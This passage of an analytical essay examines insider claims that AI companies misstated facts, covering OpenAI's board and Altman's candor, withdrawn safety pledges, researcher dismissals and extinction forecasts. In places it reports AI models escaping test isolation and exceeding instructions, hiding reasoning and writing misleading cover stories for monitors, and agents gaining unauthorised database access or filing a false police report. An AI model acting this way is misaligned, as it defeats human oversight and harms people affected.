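Whichever reading is right, the state did not get a report of what OpenAI knew within 15 days of discovering the attack, and had to subpoena that information months later. In August, OpenAI proposed expanding California's requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that the extra costs could protect large companies like OpenAI from smaller competitors. He may be right, but requiring companies to report escapes from tests would also give investigators a dated record to compare with a company's assurances.

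### Promises that companies withdrew

Some of the best-known disputes over AI safety commitments are about promises that companies gave up. KQED reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers.

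Anthropic made one of the most visible changes. Its framework had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 the company published a new version without that unconditional commitment, and Time magazine reported that it had dropped its central safety pledge. Anthropic argued, among other things, that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. People can think the change was a serious mistake, or a betrayal of employees who joined because of the pledge, without thinking that Anthropic lied about it, because the company told the public that the rule had changed.

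OpenAI did something similar in August, when it said its Preparedness Framework was out of date and that it was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it improved its safeguards. This open change of policy does not settle whether OpenAI was following the old rules while they were in force.

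A company can still make a misstatement after withdrawing a promise if it keeps talking as though the promise were in force. The Future of Life Institute made a similar accusation when it said that the four companies had publicly suggested they were open to pausing even as they weakened their commitments to pause. But "open to pausing" is vague, and a chief executive can sincerely support an international pause while refusing to stop alone. The accusation would be much stronger if, for example, a company deleted a rule in February that required it to stop training in some situation, and an executive told a legislator in April that the company was still bound by it. Anyone could check that by comparing the testimony with the two versions of the framework.

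Containment failures at other companies are harder to compare with OpenAI's. In April 2026 a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than it was asked to. Anthropic disclosed the incident, and according to KQED, it and OpenAI were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such failures by July. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had none, may not have noticed them or may have chosen not to disclose them. If one of them has told customers that its tests are secure while its staff have recorded escapes, an employee who has seen those records could already make a misstatement claim.

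## Board candor: what OpenAI's directors were told

A company's directors are better placed to catch a false statement than its investors or customers are. They can ask for almost any document, question the staff, and dismiss the chief executive without proving anything in court. But most directors work part-time, and much of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive they are supposed to oversee.

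In November 2023 OpenAI's directors concluded that they could not rely on what Sam Altman told them and fired him. Five days later he was CEO again, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

### Why the board depended on Altman

At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's directors oversee the people who manage it, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. He said one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and he thought a board could not accept one who failed to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but few experts on either side would dispute this part of his evidence.

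The law is also stricter about what executives tell directors than about what companies tell investors. OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit corporation. In a 2020 case about the merger of the consulting firm Towers Watson, Delaware's Supreme Court treated a fact as material to directors if it was relevant and important enough to matter to their decision-making. Investors cannot sue over pure silence under the *Macquarie* ruling, but a chief executive has a duty to tell the board important things whether or not anyone asks, so a board can object to silence.

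OpenAI's structure made this duty unusually important. At an ordinary company, shareholders who distrust the directors can vote to replace them. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit business and was responsible for the nonprofit's mission of developing artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit. Microsoft had provided around $13 billion but had no vote on the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it could resist pressure from investors. But the board could oversee the company only if its leaders kept the directors informed. If Altman gave them a wrong account of a safety review, no one outside the board had both the duty and the power to step in.

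The nonprofit still controls the business after the restructuring described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Those nine have to supervise the company on the nonprofit's behalf while also serving as the company's directors.

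### A charge without particulars

The board announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. GZERO Media's *OpenAI’s Altman incident under investigation* notes that the board failed to provide specifics.

The announcement identified the audience but not the other three parts of a misstatement claim: what Altman had told the directors, when he had said it, and what he had known at the time. Outsiders therefore could not check the charge, and Altman could only deny it in general terms. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

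More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 recounts in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The letter shows how much they wanted him back, but it is poor evidence about his candor. Few of them had ever attended a board meeting, the directors had shown them no examples of a lack of candor, and many owned equity that would have lost most of its value if the company collapsed.

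The directors may have stayed silent partly because some of their examples came from executives who still worked at OpenAI, and Altman would easily have guessed which ones. The complaint was also hard to summarise. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher on the board, later testified that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she said the pattern concerned his honesty, his candor and his resistance to oversight.

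Still, a single dated example would have helped the directors a great deal, because they were asking hundreds of people to accept a serious accusation on trust.

### Three accounts of safety reviews

The best-documented examples became public much later, mainly in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026 and at the trial a month later. Three involve the deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models before release. This section calls it "the safety panel" because it was separate from the board of directors.

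#### The features of GPT-4

According to The New Yorker, Altman assured the directors at a board meeting in December 2022 that the safety panel had approved a range of features in the unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task, and the other used it as a personal assistant.

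This is close to a complete misstatement claim. It has a date, a statement and a record on the same subject, and Toner both heard the statement and obtained the record. It lacks evidence of what Altman knew. His staff might have told him that all the features had passed, or he might have remembered that most had passed and forgotten the exceptions. An email telling him that the two features were still waiting for approval would rule out the first explanation and make the second much less likely. Outsiders also have only other people's accounts of the board's minutes and the documentation.

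Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection of events at OpenAI. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*). If that is true, he did not lie about GPT-4. But even if a chief executive is only careless about which features have passed a safety review, the board still has to check everything he says.

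#### The release in India

As McCauley left the same meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about a "breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of the model there before the safety panel finished its review. The New Yorker reports that Altman had not mentioned this to the directors during many hours of briefings.

Microsoft first denied to The New York Times in 2024 that its tests in India had used OpenAI's models, then acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 before the panel reviewed it. It said the panel gave its approval later.

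Altman allegedly failed to tell the board about the release. Investors would struggle to build a case on such an omission, but directors could reasonably complain, since they had just discussed whether GPT-4's features had been through the panel. Evidence of when Altman learned of the release is again missing. His silence was a serious failure if he had known for weeks, but not a failure at all if he found out the same day as McCauley. He may also have known but thought a small test by a partner was too minor to raise.

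Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model posed no major risk. According to CryptoRank, she worried about the precedent and wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". If people can skip the panel when a model seems safe, it won't be much use for catching models that seem safe but aren't.

#### The approval of GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, 11 days before the board dismissed Altman. While the company was preparing the release, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go before the safety panel. She asked Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, who replied on Slack that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression, according to The New Yorker. OpenAI told the magazine that it was not a big deal.

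Describing the episode under oath, Murati said that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks (2026), *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

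Kwon's written record is excellent evidence because he wrote it at the time, ran the department that Altman had cited, and had no obvious reason to embarrass his chief executive. It shows that Altman's account of the legal advice was probably wrong. It does not quite show that Altman knew it was wrong, because another lawyer might have given him that impression, or he might have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon.

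A bigger problem with using the episode to defend the board's charge is that Altman was speaking to Murati, who was not a director. The directors could reasonably treat it as a warning about how he handled safety reviews, but it is not an example of him misleading them.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer, an expert on governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told people that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board should not tolerate this, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about assumed facts, so his answer is not evidence that they were true.

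Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policies. According to McCauley, Altman then falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley knows what she wanted, so she can contradict that claim without a document. But she presumably didn't hear Altman say it, and the other director might have mistaken a guess about her views for a report of them.

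### Sutskever's memos

Ilya Sutskever, who had announced the pledge of computing power with Jan Leike in July 2023, gave his fellow directors about seventy pages of memos that autumn, containing Slack messages and personnel documents with his commentary. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had prepared the document at the board's request, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an earlier deposition, he said the document was 52 pages long. The figure of about seventy, which comes from The New Yorker, may include a separate memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

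Sutskever confirmed in court that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Farrow and Marantz reviewed Sutskever's memos and also had notes kept by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. They were more restrained, writing that neither collection contained a smoking gun. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

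Suppose the memos described ten incidents, each with a 70% chance of an innocent explanation. If the incidents were independent, the chance that all ten were innocent would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, so a board would be wrong to dismiss each one separately.

But the incidents may well be related, since an executive with a bad memory could make ten false statements without lying. A colleague who spends a year looking for false statements will also find more of them than someone who isn't looking, and a chief executive has thousands of conversations in a year. To know whether Altman was unusual, a director would ideally want a similar file on a chief executive whom everybody considers honest, but nobody has one.

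The examples may also come from fewer people than they seem to. Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that most or perhaps all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of the stories with the people in them. The memo does not corroborate Murati's testimony where it relies on her. Kwon's Slack message is still good evidence no matter who took the screenshot, and Toner's request for the GPT-4 documents did not depend on Murati.

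### Altman's defenders and his accusers' interests

At the trial, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo asked whether that was true of everything he had ever said, Altman conceded that he had surely been untruthful at some points in his life (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Almost anyone under oath would have to say something similar, though this answer made headlines.

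Two of the directors who replaced Altman's critics defended him in more detail. Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had worked with him almost daily for six months and had found him highly forthcoming. They were in a good position to judge, but they were describing the months after he had lost his job over concerns about his candor, when he had every reason to be careful. Toner and McCauley were describing the years before, so both pairs of directors could be right.

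Sutskever and Murati both helped to bring Altman back, but this was not necessarily a retraction, because somebody can believe that a chief executive is untruthful and also that the company cannot survive without him. Sutskever signed the letter supporting Altman's reinstatement and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. But he explained in court that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed, and he stood by having written the memo. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman. In her deposition, Toner criticised Murati for waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind.

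OpenAI can fairly point out that many of Altman's critics now compete with him. Musk owns xAI through SpaceX, Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed that in the days after the dismissal, OpenAI's remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. A suspicious reader could see the talks as a motive for dismissing Altman, although the directors needed to replace him quickly.

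Sutskever, however, testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had more to lose than almost anyone if his evidence damaged the company. Kwon was OpenAI's general counsel when he wrote his message and was still an executive there in 2026. Toner and McCauley did not found competing AI companies, but they have an interest in showing that they were right to fire Altman.

### The WilmerHale review

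After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, when Altman also rejoined the board. According to the company, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Heath, in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing*).

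OpenAI's summary also said that:

- the old board had acted within its discretion in dismissing him;
- the cause was a loss of trust, and not concern about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors;
- the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer them.

The last criticism is strong. If the directors had shown Altman the GPT-4 documentation and asked him to explain it, they might have learned something about what he knew, and they would at least have had his answer on record.

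The summary does not include a finding on whether Altman told the directors anything false. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" means only that the board was free to keep him. Under that finding, he could have made several false statements that were not serious enough to require his removal, or none. The lawyers also found that the directors were entitled to dismiss him, so a reader could quote the review in support of either side.

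A full report could have settled much of this by listing the alleged statements alongside the relevant documents, but The New Yorker found that WilmerHale never wrote one. The lawyers gave their findings orally to Taylor and Summers. Oral briefings are common when a company is worried about lawsuits, because the other side may obtain a written report. But they leave later directors, and everyone else, with almost nothing to check, even though the evidence about the chief executive's candor ran to 30,000 documents.

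### The SEC's inquiry

The board's announcement also drew scrutiny from the SEC. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the agency was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The SEC had sent the company a subpoena in December 2023, according to TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors*. Capital Brief's *SEC probes whether OpenAI investors were misled during leadership tumult* adds that officials were examining Altman's internal communications.

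A chief executive can make a false statement to the board without making one to investors. If he wrongly tells directors in October that a new model has passed its safety review, and investors never hear the claim, he may have broken his duty to the board, but he has not misled anyone who bought shares. The SEC would have something to investigate if the company repeated the claim in a November presentation for a share sale. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares around this time, at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Prospective investors would have wanted to know if the directors distrusted the chief executive's account of the business.

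The SEC apparently started with the board's accusation and then looked for a misleading statement behind it. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the Journal's article, some people familiar with the inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's announcement. One of them said the agency had not pointed to any specific statement by Altman that it considered misleading.

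The SEC has announced no charges and has not said publicly whether the inquiry is over. It has until sometime in 2028 to seek penalties over anything OpenAI told investors in 2023, but nearly three years of silence suggests that it did not find an easy case. The silence is even weaker evidence about the directors' complaint, because the SEC was investigating what OpenAI told investors.

### What the witnesses in Musk's lawsuit swore to

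Musk's lawsuit, in which twelve former employees had earlier asked to file a brief, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Toner, McCauley and Murati testified under oath on video, and Sutskever and Altman did so in person.

| Witness | Evidence about Altman's candor | What the witness knew first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | He had written that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" | His own dealings with Altman, though many of his examples came from Murati |
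| Murati | Altman gave her an untrue account of the legal advice on a safety review | What Altman and Kwon each told her |
| Toner | The board acted on a pattern involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight | What the directors heard from Altman and why they voted to dismiss him |
| McCauley | The directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" | Her own doubts, the board's discussions and her own view of Toner |
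| Altman | He was not trying to deceive the board | His own intentions |

The oath makes this evidence more valuable than an anonymous interview, because a witness who knowingly lies about a conversation risks prosecution. It adds much less support to a judgment such as "pattern of lying", because Sutskever could sincerely believe that even if he had misunderstood the incidents behind it. Murati's evidence is the most useful to an outsider because she described two particular conversations, one of which can be checked against a written message.

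Only Altman could testify directly about his intentions, and he had the strongest reason to describe them favourably. His accusers can challenge his account only with documents showing what he had read or heard before he spoke. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The tactic made sense because the case depended partly on whether jurors believed him, but it meant that his candor towards the board came up as background to a different dispute.

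That dispute was about OpenAI's promises to Musk. According to Fortune (2026), the judge and jury had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use his money for a charitable purpose, and whether the two men had later broken it. Musk testified that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. His side had a 2017 email in which Altman wrote, "I remain enthusiastic about the non profit structure!" The email is weak evidence of a promise, however, and Sutskever testified that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

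The jury did not decide that question. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Michigan Public (2026) noted that the jurors had "sidestepped questions at the heart of Musk's case".

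Neither Altman's supporters nor his critics can therefore cite the verdict as a finding on whether he was honest with his board. A win for Musk would not have settled that question either, because it would have decided what OpenAI's founders owed to a donor who left the board in 2018, nearly five years before Toner asked to see the safety panel's approvals.

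## How the claim compares with other insider claims, and what it cannot show

Altman's critics on the board accused him of telling particular people things that were untrue. Most of the insiders who left or lost their jobs at AI companies in 2026 instead said that their employer had punished them for speaking up, that its culture was careless, or that its technology might kill everyone. These accusations may well matter more than an accusation of making a false statement, but they are usually harder to check.

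| Accusation | What would settle it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| A contract contains an unlawful term | The wording of the contract | In the employee's copy |
| The company said something it knew was false | The statement, and a dated record of what the speakers knew | The statement is usually public, but the record is inside the company |
| The company punished someone for raising concerns | The reason managers acted | In their messages, if they wrote it down |
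| The company's culture is careless | Many of its decisions, judged by an agreed standard of care | Scattered across the company, if people can agree on a standard |
| The technology will probably cause a disaster | A reliable forecast | Partly in test results, but mostly in events that have not happened |

The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements belongs in the first row.

### Dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

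Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

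The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them, which NPR collected from their posts on X:

- Korbak said the company objected to the way he had communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the attack, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property.
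- Wang said the company fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, she wrote, and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

Both sides agree that Korbak talked to METR. They disagree about whether he broke a rule, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who broke the same rule but had never annoyed anyone. Wang's explanation covers why she had access to the inbox, but not whether she opened it after she stopped needing it.

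Judging OpenAI's motive would require knowing how it treated other employees who did the same thing. Suppose that ten employees sent material to outside partners without permission last year. If the company warned nine of them and fired only the one who had campaigned for outside evaluators, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. If it fired all ten, the campaigner would have a weak case. The public does not have OpenAI's records of such cases. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not describe the violations, possibly to protect their privacy, so outsiders cannot check its account.

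An OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." This is a factual statement to an identified audience. The dispute over why OpenAI dismissed Korbak would also become a misstatement claim if a manager's message showed that his concerns were the reason, and the research leader had seen that message.

A suit against xAI raises the same problem with a different kind of evidence. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety, particularly with its chatbot Grok, "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law. He says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before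 he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

The timing is suggestive, but the presentation would have been scheduled whatever Ba's reason was. Kim's own account also makes it harder to turn his case into a misstatement claim. He says that Elon Musk expected xAI to test its models properly and that Ba, Musk's deputy, flouted his instructions. If so, Musk could have sincerely promised investors safe AI.

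California law gives an employee some help with proving motive, but investors who sue for securities fraud get no such help. Under the state's main whistleblower statute, the employee has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer, which has the records, must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Even a clear win for Kim or the OpenAI researchers would prove little about AI, because a company can unlawfully fire someone whose warning is mistaken. It may also have lawful grounds to fire someone whose warning is right. An insider who copies documents to prove that executives lied, for instance, may break a confidentiality rule, which gives the company a plausible reason to dismiss her.

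### A complaint about culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had spent three and a half years there and wrote the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Explaining his decision in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that its failure to stop its models from going rogue during tests showed that the stakes had become too high for that approach. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him praising his former colleagues and saying that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". In a radio interview, he called the culture "broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

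Robinson's complaint was about haste, and it would stand even if every sentence in the reports was true. He would have been unusually well placed to make a misstatement claim, because he had written 12 safety reports and knew the evidence behind each sentence.

The claim would also be hard to refute, because people can see the same event as evidence for either side. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed its own safety tests. The company could reasonably cite this as proof that its staff take safety seriously, and Robinson could answer that a careful company would not have come so close to launching the model. Someone checking the claim would need to examine many launches, including those that went well and that no insider wrote about.

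Robinson's claim is better than most complaints about culture because he suggested a standard. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent a single human mistake from causing a disaster. Someone checking his claim could ask how many safeguards have to fail before an AI agent under test can reach the internet. If there are three, and each fails independently in one test out of 100, all three will fail together in one test out of a million. If all three depend on the same engineer configuring the network correctly, the real figure could be close to one in 100. An auditor with access to the systems could find out whether the safeguards are independent. People would still disagree about whether an AI company needs nuclear standards, and OpenAI's documents can't settle that.

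OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. This doesn't contradict Robinson, who complained that the company wasn't careful enough, not that it was doing nothing.

### A forecast of extinction

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor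 would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he also said the risks from current models were low.

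In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objected that the public would take the number for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. His objection is sound, though limited. We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain, but we can't test forecasts of extinction this way.

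Waiting ten years would hardly help test the risk estimate, and nobody will be alive to confirm Hubinger's fear if it comes true. Suppose someone thinks the risk for the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If everyone is still alive in 2036, she should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only about 52%, because survival was by far the most likely outcome on either estimate.

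But Gold's objection applies equally to an engineer who confidently puts the risk at 0.1%, so it casts doubt on all precise figures and doesn't justify assuming that the risk is small. Forecasters could build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as how often next year's models will try to evade monitoring, though someone who answers these well might still be bad at predicting catastrophe.

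### When the company agrees that its product is dangerous

Hubinger's reply also shows the main limit of a misstatement claim, which is that it is hard to make about a risk the company has disclosed. An insider would struggle to accuse Anthropic of hiding the possibility of extinction, because one of its senior researchers had posted about it on X and its filing for investors warned of existential risks.

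Suppose one AI company believes its next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and says so when asked. A competitor believes its own model has a 0.1% chance and tells everyone the risk is zero. If both beliefs are accurate, the first company's model is 50 times as dangerous, but only the second company has misstated the risk. Ranking the companies by honesty about risk would therefore put the one with the more dangerous model first.

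This limit does not excuse false statements about specific facts. A company that warns of human extinction can still lie about the result of a particular test, and a frank warning can even make a later false statement easier to prove. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. If an executive had told investors in October that the company had such a plan, an outsider could have compared her statement with his post, which has a date and a named author with direct knowledge of the work. She might have said that she disagreed with him, but she would have had to explain what the plan was.

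On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court, using the companies' own frank statements against them. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). They want to stop the companies from developing advanced systems that spread the means to make bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks.

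Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with a list of the defendants' warnings about AI. The nonprofits agree with the warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong". Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

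California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the nonprofits do not need to show that anybody lied. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own words as evidence, but those words are much better evidence of what executives believed than of whether they were right. Altman's remark about the end of the world is 11 years old, and he followed it with a prediction that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. The nonprofits also describe events that have already happened, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and another sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. These events do not depend on anyone's forecast, but they are far less serious than the use of a bioweapon.

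In their suit, the nonprofits called the companies "frank". Four days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for misleading people about how it monitored and contained its models. Both suits could be right, because OpenAI may have been honest about the danger in general but dishonest about its precautions.

If the nonprofits' tactic succeeds and a judge orders a company to stop work partly because its chief executive warned of a catastrophe, other chief executives will have a reason to warn less. Companies that sell shares to the public can't stay silent about serious risks, because investors may sue if their filings omit them, but no similar rule requires researchers to post their honest estimates on X.

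### Staff doubts about unreleased models

An Axios report published on 24 November looks at first like a very large misstatement claim. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

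A misstatement claim also requires a public statement that the doubts contradict, and there is no obvious one from Anthropic. A spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Hubinger had already written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The anonymous employees expressed more alarm than the company did officially, but their account was broadly consistent with its statements.

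A statement OpenAI made after Robinson's resignation comes closer. Constantin reported that the company said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. If staff could not control some of its models in tests at the time, that assurance looks doubtful.

A checker would still need to know which of the test failures were OpenAI's, because the sources described the two companies together. She would also need results from before early October, when the company gave the assurance, and evidence that they had reached whoever approved it. Then she would have to decide what "making sure" meant. OpenAI had recently paused some of its training, and it could argue that stopping work on a model is a way of managing it safely. A dated test report with the words "we cannot reliably contain this model", followed by an executive's reply and no change of plan, would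 answer most of that argument.

Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. This complaint weakens a misstatement claim, because an executive who does not grasp the danger can sincerely tell the public that everything is under control.

The doubts would matter more if one of the companies released such a model. Suppose OpenAI publishes a safety report saying it considers the safeguards sufficient. Whether this was misleading would depend partly on how many of the safety staff disagreed, as with the opinions in *Omnicare*. "Many employees" could mean a few dissenters on each team or nearly everybody. Axios' two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but some may not work at either company, and the two companies together employ thousands of people. An internal vote or signed objections from the people who tested the model would be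 far more useful than another two dozen anonymous interviews.

### ExxonMobil's climate projections

Company scientists in at least one other industry privately forecast a disaster before those in AI did. ExxonMobil's researchers spent decades projecting how much burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and enough time has passed to check whether they were right.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Science, 2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which is close to what happened.

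The study also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no change scores zero. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 72%, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

In public, the company's leaders sounded much less certain than its scientists. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, on sheer speculation". ExxonMobil has rejected the accusation that it knew the truth and hid it, and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. It can also point out that its researchers published much of their work in journals, though few members of the public read those. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes found that 81% of the company's newspaper advertisements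 on climate change expressed doubt about it, while about 80% of its internal documents acknowledged that it was real and caused by people.

A misstatement claim against Raymond would depend on what ExxonMobil's scientists had told its managers by 1999, rather than on the accuracy figures that made the headlines. Even if the planet had stopped warming in 2000, "sheer speculation" would still have been a strange description of two decades of his company's modelling. For such a claim, the study's more useful finding is that ExxonMobil's projections agreed with those of independent scientists, because executives could have seen that agreement at the time. Similarly, an insider at an AI company who has an alarming forecast does not have to prove the forecast right to show that an executive misdescribed it.

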